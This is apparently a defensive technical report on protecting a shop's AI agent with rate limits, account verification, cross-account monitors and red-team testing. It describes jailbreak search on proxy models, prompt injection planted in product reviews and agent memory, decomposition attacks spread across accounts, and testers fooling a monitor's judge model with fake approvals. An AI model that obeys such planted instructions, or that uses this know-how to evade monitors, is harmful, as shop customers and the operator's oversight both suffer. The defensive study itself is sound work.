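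China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations "groundless" and a pretext for industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who points out that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that several independent researchers saw no evidence for the US government's claims about that model.

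The agencies' document contains at least one doubtful date. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. However, both Anthropic and OpenAI have complained. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

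A defender can use the figures without deciding who was behind the accounts. The averages per account depend only on whether Anthropic counted the exchanges correctly and grouped the right accounts together. Anthropic could plausibly have grouped some accounts wrongly, because the proxy networks also served unrelated customers.

### Attacks that need few attempts

An attacker can develop prompts mostly on another model, such as one running on their own computers, where no operator limits or records the attempts. Only the finished prompts then reach the shop's agent. Brodt and colleagues cite 2023 research on strings of text that got harmful requests past several different models, so the attacker may not need a copy of the agent's own model.

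If one in five prompts prepared this way also worked on the shop's agent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded. One in five is only an illustration, because the real share depends on the two models and on the safeguards around the agent. But a limit of 200 requests a day has no effect on ten attempts, ten requests give a window detector very little data, and ten one-second challenges take only ten seconds of computation. An operator who measures the agent's attack curve should therefore include prompts prepared on other models, and count only the attempts made on the agent itself.

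An attacker who searches for working prompts on the target itself can also reuse them many times. Anthropic describes a case in which a lab sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A cap of 200 requests a day would have stretched that search to 60 days for one account, but it would have done nothing against a second attacker who obtained the successful prompts.

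In indirect prompt injection, the attempts come from the victims' own agents. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a product review, and 10,000 people's agents read it. If the instruction works on 0.2% of readings, the rate Anthropic reported for single attempts on Claude Opus 5, about 20 agents will obey it. The real number could be zero or thousands, because a given instruction may fail on every reading or work on most of them.

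A single successful attack can also have lasting effects. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks that store hostile instructions in an agent's memory, where later sessions pick them up, and attacks that spread from one user's agent to another's. They divide an attack into seven stages, from entry to final goal, and count how many documented attacks went through at least four. The count is 21 in their abstract and 15 in their introduction. By either count, an attacker who gets in once can often do much more without searching for another way in.

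Grouping activity by the source the agents read can expose planted text that per-account time windows miss. If the agents of 20 unrelated customers each email the same unfamiliar address after reading the same page, the pattern is conspicuous even though each agent sent only one email. To detect it, the operator needs a record of what each agent read before it acted.

### What delay is worth

A slower attack gives the operator time to update its safeguards. Updates tend to weaken individual jailbreaks, so the useful measure is how many attempts an attacker gets between updates. If the shop updates its safeguards every two weeks, a cap of 200 attempts a day allows one account 2,800 attempts against each version. In the running example, that many attempts achieve 78% of goals. A cap of 20 a day allows 280 attempts, which achieve 49%, but an attacker with ten accounts still gets 2,800. Attackers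 can also reuse some of what they learned before an update, since prompts that nearly worked are good starting points for new attempts.

Limits also slow the losses after an attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker with a working prompt and 50 accounts can claim two $50 refunds a day on each account. The shop loses $5,000 a day until somebody notices and fixes the problem, so the loss reaches $70,000 if that takes two weeks. The limit on refunds therefore protects the shop much better if someone reads the alarms every day.

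A long attack leaves more evidence, if the operator keeps it. An account making 200 attempts a day needs 50 days to make 10,000, so a shop that deletes its logs after 30 days never has a complete record of the search. Keeping logs for longer lets the operator find the earlier attempts after one succeeds, but it also means storing customers' messages for longer.

Delaying an attempt to copy a model matters because the model's answers lose value when a better model appears. MiniMax switched to the new Claude model within a day, which suggests that copiers want the latest one. Slowing a campaign by several months might leave the copier with answers from an outdated model. However, a limit on each account is unlikely to cause a delay that long if the copier has thousands of accounts.

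Slowing an attacker down helps least when a single success causes permanent harm. A shop can cancel a false refund or replace a weak filter, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's home address. If an attacker needs 50 days to get the address, the delay protects the customer only if the shop fixes the weakness in that time.

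## Linking accounts and making new ones costly

An attacker benefits from having fifty accounts because the operator judges each one separately and because replacing an account takes little money or effort. The operator can compare activity across accounts, so that suspicious requests count together even when they come from different accounts. It can also make new accounts harder to get by requiring verification or payment, or less useful by setting low limits for newcomers.

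### Remembering an account's most suspicious requests

Some harmful projects consist of requests that look harmless one at a time, so a filter that judges single messages has little evidence of harm. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for defences against this kind of misuse. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge into 4,800 more dangerous ones. They kept only those that several strong models answered the same way, that Claude refused and that weak models usually got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. An attacker needs a strong model's help to answer them, but the model refuses if asked directly.

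The test then measures whether a detector can tell fragments of these questions from fragments of similar questions that models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, had an AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.60 on single fragments and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training the filter on examples of both attacks raised its AUC to 0.76 on fragments and 0.89 on jailbreaks, so the fragments remained harder to recognise.

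A detector can do better if it judges the account's history. The simplest version reads up to about a hundred of the latest messages. This worked when half of them were harmful, but harmless messages can push the harmful ones out of the window. Brown and colleagues therefore kept the 30 most suspicious messages from the account's whole history and had a language model judge them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. A large share of harmless messages still caused many false alarms with either judge.

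This memory is useless if the attacker starts again with a new account. The paper argues that switching accounts is a burden, because each new one may need its own payment method and verification, and that opening and rotating accounts can itself produce an unusual pattern. It gives no measurements to support this. Its real-world example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped partly by banning accounts, but Anthropic did not say how the activity was spread across them. In the copying campaigns, new accounts replaced banned ones, so the burden was evidently bearable.

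### Collecting evidence across accounts

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same kind of memory for each group of similar requests instead of for each account. It handles each request in six steps.

1. **Score.** An ordinary safety monitor, itself a language model, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
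2. **Embed.** The system converts the conversation to an embedding.
3. **Assign.** It compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its centre a little. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. The system merges clusters that keep attracting the same conversations.
4. **Store.** Each cluster keeps a list of suspicious conversations from all accounts, without duplicates and with the most suspicious first.
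5. **Escalate.** The system calls a second model in two situations. Either the request scored high, though not high enough for an outright refusal, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence. For the latter, the sum of its k highest scores must pass a threshold, and at least k earlier conversations must each score above a minimum.
6. **Judge.** The second model reads the new request beside the most suspicious entries in the cluster, each marked with its session, and allows or refuses the request. Its instructions treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

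Suppose k is 5 and the threshold for the sum is 2. Five accounts each send the shop one odd refund request, and each request scores 0.4. The ordinary monitor would let each one through, but the fifth brings the sum to 2 and triggers the second model. A thousand ordinary refund questions that score 0.01 each would not trigger it, because only the five highest scores count and they add up to 0.05.

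The clusters also make the search fast enough for live traffic. The system compares each request only with the cluster centres, and thousands of conversations can share one centre. Comparing each request with every earlier conversation would take longer as the records grew.

### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 cybersecurity tasks that an attacker had divided among several accounts. They mixed these attacks into records of honest coding agents and web assistants, using 10 or 100 honest conversations per attack conversation. At the larger ratio, 272 attack conversations were hidden among 27,200 honest ones. The baseline was the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, judging each conversation separately. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and an honest conversation counted as a false positive if it contained a refusal.

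| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

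The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the baseline had to refuse more than twice as many honest conversations to catch 85% of attacks.

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At the larger ratio, its detection time was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a baseline that caught 68.3% of attacks. A missed attack counts at its full length, so part of the gain comes from missing fewer attacks rather than detecting them sooner. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, because only the rest went to the second model.

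According to the abstract, the advantage narrows as honest traffic grows very large. The table mainly shows the monitor itself getting worse. With 10 honest conversations per attack conversation, it caught 87.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 3.09%, while with 100 it caught 85.0% at a rate of 4.30%. At the larger ratio, it still led the baseline by about 11 percentage points.

At a shop with 1,000 honest conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would lead the shop to wrongly refuse about 15 customers daily, so it should respond to the second model's flags with something milder than a refusal. Questions about refunds also resemble one another more than programming tasks do, so an attacker's cluster at the shop would probably contain more honest customers.

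### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months and could see all its scores and clusters. They made over 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs. In early versions, changing vocabulary could split one attack between neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so the monitor now checks several related clusters at once. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious entries reduced that problem.

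The second model has its own weakness because it reads text written by attackers. Some testers planted fake approvals in their messages to mislead it. The monitor still caught 528 of the 644 sessions with fake approvals, or 82%.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks in the exercise, which Brown and colleagues did not expect. It helped because the testers reused variants of their prompts even after switching to another user ID. The more related activity in other sessions, the more often the monitor flagged a harmful request. More activity within the same conversation helped only at first. This may be the most useful finding for the shop, since searching for a working refund prompt means trying such variants. However, the paper gives no false-positive rate for this part, and Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence.

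Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude more generally that if the operator cannot link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can retry blocked requests, a monitor that examines only requests cannot provide strong protection without blocking many legitimate ones. The cross-account monitor works to the extent that similar wording reveals the attacker's requests. An operator who needs stronger protection has to find evidence outside the text or make accounts costly.

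### Links outside the text

A shop already holds some of that evidence, such as payment cards, delivery addresses and phone numbers. Shared payment methods helped expose one of the copying campaigns. The shop can give all accounts that share a card a single token bucket, even before it suspects anyone. An attacker with fifty accounts and one card then gets the allowance of one account. In the bound from the previous section, K becomes the number of cards.

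Accounts that share a payment card sometimes belong to different people, such as a couple or ten employees using a company card. The employees would hardly notice a shared limit of 200 messages a day, but blocking the card after one person's messages were flagged would lock out all ten. A shared card is therefore a good reason to give accounts a joint limit, but not to block them all when one is flagged.

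### The price of a fresh identity

When accounts are hard to link, the operator can still estimate what an attacker pays for them. The cost of an attack is

accounts needed × price per account

and the number of accounts needed is the attempt budget N divided by the attempts that one account may make in the time available.

Many platforms text a code to new users to check that they have a phone number. Vendors help customers get around this check by receiving the codes on banks of SIM cards. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what these vendors charge to verify an account on each of more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide, the average was $0.12 for Amazon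 and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

The article doesn't mention any AI service, and the price covers the phone check but not the other work of setting up an account. The price is still a useful order-of-magnitude estimate. The table applies it to an attacker who wants 10,000 attempts at the shop's agent in one day.

| Messages per account per day | Accounts needed | At the British price | At the US price | At the Japanese price |
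|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | $5 | $13 | $247 |
| 20 | 500 | $50 | $130 | $2,465 |
| 5 | 2,000 | $200 | $520 | $9,860 |

Even the $13 for phone checks on fifty accounts is about 90 times the cost of solving 10,000 one-second puzzles. But it is far less than the $5,000 a day that those accounts could claim in refunds once the attacker had a working prompt. Phone checks would also have added little to the cost of the February model-copying campaigns. At the US price, checks for their 24,000 accounts would have cost about $6,200, or 0.04 cents per exchange.

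When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If an attacker also had to pay for failed attempts, the cost per account with the worse vendor would rise from $0.26 to $1.24. Much of the difference between vendors comes from the type of phone number they sell. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms now block them. A physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company is harder to block because it is hard to tell from an honest customer's.

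The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A shop can't change those rules, but it can choose which countries' numbers to accept. If it accepts all of them, the attacker pays the Russian price of $0.08 even when every honest customer lives in Japan. Accepting only Japanese numbers would make each account about 60 times as expensive, but it would exclude new residents and visitors who only have foreign numbers.

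A phone number costs a vendor more than these prices suggest, but the vendor can use one SIM card to sell verifications for hundreds of platforms and recover the card's cost many times over. Adding another platform costs almost nothing, which helps explain why a phone check is so weak on its own.

### Low limits until an account has a history

The table also shows that cutting a new account's allowance from 200 messages a day to 5 makes the attacker buy 40 times as many accounts. Anthropic gives new organisations low limits partly for this reason, and Liu and Camp's email scheme gave new senders harder puzzles.

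An attacker can spend less by waiting. At 5 messages a day, an account makes 50 attempts in ten days, so 10,000 attempts would take 200 accounts, which cost $52 at the US price. The starting limit therefore raises the attacker's costs or slows the attack, but it doesn't do both to the extent that the table's last row may suggest.

If an account's limit rises from the starting level with age alone, an attacker can open accounts, leave them idle for a month and then use them all at once. Paid orders that the customer has kept are a better basis for raising it. If the attacker lost $5 on each order in shipping and resale value, requiring three such orders would cost them $15 per account, or $750 for fifty accounts.

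Accounts with a good history can be bought. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers*, a security company's survey of this market, found Google advertising accounts with elevated trust offered for £5 to €300. Another shop sold TikTok accounts that it described as identity-verified under China's registration rules. These are asking prices, so they don't prove that the accounts work, but they suggest that identity checks make people pay for accounts without limiting how many one person can control.

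The operator can compare the price of creating an account with what an attacker can take through it before anyone notices. If a new account can claim two $50 refunds a day, it is worth $100 on its first day to an attacker with a working prompt, so a 26-cent phone check will not deter anyone. If a person has to approve refunds until the account has three kept orders, a new account is worth much less, and an older one costs $15 to prepare. Older accounts still need a tight refund limit, because an attacker would profit from spending $15 to claim $100.

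### Limiting a user without identifying them

The methods so far all require the operator to learn more about its customers. Anonymous credentials avoid some of this by using cryptography to let users prove that a trusted party has verified them and that they have not used up their allowance, without revealing who they are or which earlier requests were theirs.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that thousands of people may use an agent that runs in the same few data centres on identical software. A website that blocks the source of an attack may therefore block everyone who uses that agent. The company behind the agent knows its users and could vouch for them without passing on their names.

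Privacy Pass, an existing standard, already does this with single-use passes. (The standard calls them tokens.) In its most widely used form, a user obtains and spends a pass as follows, leaving out some padding:

1. The user's software picks a random number m and a second random number s. It sends the issuer m × s^e mod n, where e and n form the issuer's public key. The issuer can't recover m from this product.
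2. The agent company confirms that the user is logged in and has passes left, for example from an allowance of 100 an hour. The issuer then signs the disguised number by raising it to a secret power d.
3. The keys are related so that s^(e × d) equals s mod n. The result is therefore m^d × s, and the software divides it by s. What remains, m^d, is a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
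4. The user sends m and the signature to a website. The website checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has spent m before.

The allowance limits how many passes each user gets, and nobody can link a used pass to when it was issued. But these passes are awkward for large numbers of requests. Issuing each one takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, or about 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. A user can't use the same pass at two websites without letting them link the visits. A website also can't cancel a misbehaving user's other passes, because it can't tell which ones they are.

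Newer designs replace multiple passes with one credential. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the issuer signs once and the user can make up to N requests to each website, including several at once. A website still can't revoke the credential after an attack.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a token bucket held by the user, in the form of a credential with a hidden balance. With each request, the user's software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the balance is large enough without revealing it. The server deducts credits for the request and returns a fresh credential with the new balance. It can deduct more for a suspicious request, like the surcharge for flagged prompts, or return nothing, which ends the user's access without revealing who they are. In exchange for this control, each request has to wait for the credential from the previous one.

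In Cloudflare's measurements, the server needed 0.74 milliseconds to check an ARC presentation and 1.8 milliseconds to check and renew an ACT credential. Neither delay would be noticeable with an agent that takes several seconds to answer. Checking credentials takes more computing than checking single passes, but the server can issue an ARC credential for 1,000 requests about 70 times as fast as it can issue 1,000 passes of the quickest kind.

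Anonymous credentials don't make identities scarce. An attacker with fifty accounts at the company that vouches for users gets fifty credentials, so how well the limit works depends on the price of an account there. Anonymous credentials also remove the evidence a window detector needs to group one visitor's requests across visits. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, states that its scheme supports limits on individual agents but not lists of banned ones. A monitor that groups requests by their text could still find similar attempts, but there would be no account to close.

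### How far the standards have come

An operator can already use the single-use passes of Privacy Pass, whose issuing protocols are an IETF standard. The future of credentials that cover many requests is less certain. According to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, the Privacy Pass working group adopted one such design, ARC, on 22 October 2025, on the condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it. The record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) shows that the group dropped it on 22 July 2026. The draft expired in September, together with its companion, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026).

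The group's reason was that it had found no attractive version of ARC that stays unlinkable against quantum computers. Someone could store today's requests and use a quantum computer years later to work out which ones came from the same person. The single-use passes don't have this problem because, as Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, the disguised number hides m perfectly, so no amount of computing can recover m from it. However, a quantum computer could forge new passes, which would let an attacker escape the rate limit entirely.

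The group said it would concentrate on alternatives that keep users unlinkable. ACT was still a proposal in February 2026, when engineers from Google and Cloudflare published a draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026). Some related work is further along. David Schinazi wrote in April that Google uses the Privacy Pass extensions in production, in the mailing-list thread *Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts* (IETF, 2026). An operator who builds on ARC or ACT today should still expect to replace it.

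### What verification costs honest customers

A phone check excludes people without their own number, and a photo identity check excludes people without suitable documents. Others have both but don't want to give them to a shop. If 1,000 people a day try to open an account and 2% give up at the phone check, the shop loses 20 customers a day to impose a $13 cost on an attacker.

Checks that require no action from the customer can also be unfair. Websites often tell visitors apart by network address and browser details. Cloudflare points out that visitors who use a VPN, which hides their network address, are more likely to be blocked, and that a browser's reading mode can change its details enough to stop a page from loading. CAPTCHAs, which do require action, are particularly hard for people on phones.

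Cross-account monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. The operator has to keep suspicious conversations from many customers and show them to a model together. The operator may refuse an honest customer because of what strangers wrote, and could hardly explain the refusal without revealing their messages. Keeping only high-scoring conversations, for a limited time and without names, would reduce the harm from a leak, although it could still expose an address or order number that a customer had typed.

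The shop can avoid many of these drawbacks by asking for proof only when a customer wants something that an attacker would also want. Visitors could ask about opening hours or delivery times without an account. A phone number might raise the limit to 20 messages a day, and three orders that the customer kept might raise it to 200 and unlock automatic refunds. Customers without a phone could qualify through their orders alone.

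The open level needs a different kind of limit. An unverified identity costs nothing, so the formula gives a price of zero no matter how few messages each identity may send. The shop could put all unverified visitors in one shared bucket and give them an agent without access to refunds or customer records. If an attacker emptied that bucket, customers with accounts could still reach the agent.

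## Combining the controls and testing them

Suppose the shop now has 50,000 registered users and offers new users a 14-day free trial of its membership, which includes the agent. On a typical day, 4,000 accounts send 24,000 messages, and each message costs the shop about two cents in model use. All usage figures for this shop are illustrative, and an operator would use figures from its own logs instead.

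### The order of the controls

1. Account creation comes first, because every later control needs to know whose requests it is counting. A registered account requires a phone number. A trial also requires a payment card, with one trial per card.
2. The token bucket checks whether the account may send another message now. This takes one lookup.
3. The window detector compares the account's recent messages and tool calls with its history, which takes a few milliseconds or more.
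4. If the suspicion score passes a lower threshold, the client has to solve a proof-of-work challenge. Above a higher threshold, a member of staff takes over.
5. While the agent works, limits on tool calls cap what it can do, for example two refunds a day per account and 60 across the shop.
6. Before each model call, the software checks spending against a cap for the request, the account and the whole shop.

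The first four controls run in order from the least resource-intensive to the most. If the detector came before the bucket, a flood of messages could overload the detector. If the challenge came before the detector, every honest customer would have to solve it.

The last two controls also limit the damage from an indirect prompt injection, which gives the first four no reason to act.

### Numbers from usage records

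The shop takes four weeks of logs, removes known attacks and works out how much each active account uses in a day.

| Per account per day | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 4 | 55 | 150 | 200 |
| Refused requests | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Refunds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model cost | $0.08 | $1.20 | $3.50 | $5 |

With 4,000 active accounts, about four a day send more than 150 messages, so at most four would reach the limit of 200. The shop should check whether they are the same accounts each day. If they are, they probably belong to business customers, who can have their own limits. If the accounts change daily, the limit could affect more than a hundred people in a month. If an older limit was in force, the logs understate demand because they contain only the messages it let through.

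A shop of this size can store the time of every message, since 200 timestamps of 8 bytes for each of 50,000 accounts take 80 MB. The limit then holds exactly in every 24-hour period. A bucket with B = 20 and r = 10 a minute prevents a customer's software from sending all 200 messages at once.

Trial accounts get 20 messages, three refused requests and $0.50 of model use a day, and staff approve their refunds. The shop also caps total daily spending at $900 for registered customers, who normally cost it $450, and at $100 for trial users, who normally cost it $30. It needs these caps because 50,000 accounts spending $5 each could cost it $250,000 a day without exceeding any individual limit. When spending reaches a cap, the agent answers from prepared help pages and passes everything else to staff.

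The detector's threshold depends on how many alarms the staff can read. If customers produce 10,000 active ten-minute windows a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms a day, or 50 minutes of work at five minutes each. A rate of 1% would mean 100 false alarms and more than eight hours of work.

### Ten refused requests a day

The limit of 200 messages barely slows a search. In the running example, an attacker with one account would reach 43% of goals with 200 attempts at each. The limit on refused requests can slow a search much more, because most attempts fail and most honest customers rarely ask for anything forbidden.

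A refused request here is one that the safety filter or the agent declines as forbidden. Messages that the bucket rejects don't count, because software that retries too quickly could otherwise use up all ten refusals in seconds. After the tenth refusal, the agent can't use its refund and customer-record tools for that account until the oldest refusal is 24 hours old. The customer can still ask about delivery times, and staff can still approve a refund.

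If the system recognises every failure, 10,000 failed attempts take 1,000 account-days instead of 50. If it recognises only a fraction f of them, an account gets 10 / f attempts a day, up to the limit of 200.

| Share of failures recognised | Attempts per account per day | Account-days for 10,000 failures | Time with 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 20 days |
| 50% | 20 | 500 | 10 days |
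| 10% | 100 | 100 | 2 days |
| 5% or less | 200 | 50 | 1 day |

At 5% or below, the second limit has no effect. Failed attacks are easy to miss because an agent that resists an attack does not always refuse. It may ask for an order number or explain the returns policy as it would to any customer. The shop can catch more failed attacks if the refund tool records every request for an ineligible refund, whatever the agent tells the customer.

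Some attackers also need few attempts. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, attacked customer-service agents with a program that read the company's policy, then planned a false story and which facts to leave out, such as a ticket type that ruled out cancellation. In the airline test, they tried each of 20 forbidden requests in four conversations. With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, the attack succeeded in 70% of conversations, and at least once in four tries for 85% of the requests. For a simulated customer who simply asked for the same things, the figures were 42.5% and 60%.

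Each conversation had at most 30 turns, so four conversations take at most 120 messages and fit within one day's limit. An attacker who leaves out the disqualifying facts also gives the agent less reason to refuse, so the second limit might not apply either. Repeating the relevant policy rules before each answer worked best of three defences, but on average across five models, over 80% of requests still succeeded within four tries.

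These models date from 2024, and the attacker had the full policy, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current agent. Results also varied widely with the task. In a retail test where the agent only had to verify the customer's identity first, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 6.7% of requests in four tries. For refunds, the shop can make the refund tool check the order database instead of relying on the agent's judgement, so that a false story fails no matter how many times the attacker repeats it.

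### Honest agents that reach a limit

Business customers may run several agents at once, and the shop's own agent has one shared allowance with its model provider. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 programming agents at once on a single Anthropic key. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, and their work was lost.

Their remedy, HiveMind, is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It caps the number of simultaneous requests, raises that cap gradually while replies are fast, and halves it after an error. It also tracks the provider's limits, gives each agent a token budget, and puts urgent tasks first. If a request fails, HiveMind waits and retries it, so the only effect on the agent is a slower reply.

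Agyemang and colleagues tested it with simulated agents and a simulated provider in seven scenarios. With five agents, none failed either with or without HiveMind. With 10 to 50 agents, between 73% and 100% failed without it and between 0% and 18% with it. They then switched off parts of the system in the scenario with 11 agents:

| Configuration | Agents that failed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 0 |
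| No cap on simultaneous requests | 0 |
| No tracking of rate limits | 0 |
| No slowing down after errors | 1 |
| No retries | 7 |
| Only the cap on simultaneous requests | 9 |

Retries clearly mattered most. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because two agents failed under the complete system in the main results for the same scenario. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, and no comparison let them retry on their own. On two real model servers, no agent failed with or without HiveMind, so those tests only confirm that it adds less than 3 milliseconds to a request.

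Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would return at the same moment and hit the limit again. In *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2026) measured the effect of separate retries with clients that shared one token bucket, with capacity B = 100 and refill rate r = 80 a minute. By the bucket bound, 800 requests need at least (800 − 100) / 80 = 8.75 minutes however the clients retry, and every refused attempt is wasted.

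The usual method is exponential backoff, in which the client waits a random time after a refusal and doubles the maximum wait after each further refusal. Farkiani and colleagues designed two alternatives. In the first, each client keeps its own token bucket, raises the refill rate after a success and halves it after a refusal. In the second, clients also report their traffic and refusals to a separate server, which sends each client information on how busy the others are. The table compares both with exponential backoff at 800 requests.

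| Traffic | Own bucket: fewer refusals | Own bucket: longer total time | Shared reports: fewer refusals | Shared reports: longer total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a real search page, 27 users | 70.1% | 21.3% | 93.2% | 27.6% |
| Five simulated clients | 70.3% | 13.2% | 97.3% | 19.8% |
| 100 simulated clients | 90.5% | 23.1% | 91.7% | 11.7% |

The clients were ordinary web programs, not language-model agents, and the rate limiter gave them no information beyond the refusal. For a customer's own bucket, the shop's limiter can also report exactly how long to wait. For the allowance it shares with its provider, the shop can put all its agents' calls through one queue, as HiveMind does. Neither method restrains an attacker, who can ignore the reported wait.

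### How an attacker can lock out a victim

An attacker can also use up an honest customer's allowance so that the limit blocks the customer. Login systems have the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, requires services to limit failed login attempts on each account. If a service does this by locking the account, anyone who knows the username can lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords.

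Automatic lockouts are mostly temporary for this reason, according to the security standard reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*. But *CompChall* (2011) points out that a program can trigger the lock again, for example every 12 hours. It also estimates that support calls would cost at least $5 per user per year if each user locked an account once every five years. For 50,000 users, that is $250,000 a year.

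A challenge avoids the lockout. *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful* (2020) found that Gmail demanded a CAPTCHA after each wrong password and never locked the account during the tests. Proof of work can also spare the shop's customers a lockout, but an attacker can solve the puzzle too, so the refund tool should stay off while the account is under suspicion.

An outsider normally can't send messages from a customer's account without logging in, so limits on individual accounts are fairly safe. *SafeKeeper* (2017), a system for protecting passwords, uses them partly to keep one user's actions from restricting another. A limit tied to an order number is riskier, because a stranger may find the number on a parcel label and use up the limit. The shop should count a refund request against the order only after the buyer has logged in.

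Shared limits are the easiest to abuse. *Protecting RESTful IoT Devices from Battery Exhaustion DoS Attacks* (2019) considers a single limiter for everyone who contacts a battery-powered device. This would save the battery, but one requester could use up the limit and shut out everyone else. The shop's spend cap has the same weakness. Registered customers normally use $450 of their shared $900, so an attacker with 90 accounts at $5 each could spend the rest and deprive every registered customer of the full agent for the day.

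Because trials have a separate cap, the cheapest accounts can use up only the trial budget. The shop could also reserve part of the $900 for accounts with a long order history, and alert staff if half the budget is gone by noon.

An attacker can also exploit the safety filter. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can use a filter's false alarms to block a legitimate user's requests. So if hostile text in a web page triggers the filter, the shop should not count the refusal against the customer who asked the agent to read the page. Some filters are themselves language models, and an attacker can make them reason for a very long time. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a token budget stops this, but that the filter must then either let unchecked requests through or refuse honest ones.

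The limit can take into account that some refusals are more suspicious than others. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) does this for passwords, where an owner's typing errors look different from an attacker's guesses from a list of popular passwords. The system counts wrong guesses and also adds up their estimated popularity. In one simulation, attackers broke into 0.05% of accounts, compared with 1% under a rule that allows ten mistakes. The system wrongly locked 0.08% of accounts not under attack, compared with 4% under a rule that allows three mistakes.

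The shop could similarly count a late return as a tenth of a refusal and an attempt to override the agent's instructions as two refusals. Blocki and Zhang tested only passwords, so the shop would have to choose these weights from its own records.

### A test plan

The shop first checks that the limits work. LatticeFlow AI's *rate limiting* describes how to test them by sending more simultaneous requests than the limit allows and inspecting the responses. The shop should repeat this test on every route to the agent, including the phone app and any interface for business customers.

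Next, the shop replays four weeks of honest traffic through the controls and records whom they would have blocked. It should break the results down by type of customer, since a low average can hide a group that the controls block often. A replay cannot show how customers react to a block, for instance by sending the same message five more times. To find that out, the shop can switch the controls on for 5% of accounts before extending them to everyone.

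A red team, people hired to attack the system, then tests the deployment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a hypothetical AI developer could organise this test. Testers get a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to go easy on it. They know as much about the safeguards as a real attacker could learn, and they may use other models and anything published online. Each tester's result is a curve of the number of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent.

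Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, a tester who would have been banned is told so and receives a time penalty instead. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and that time determines the size of the penalty.

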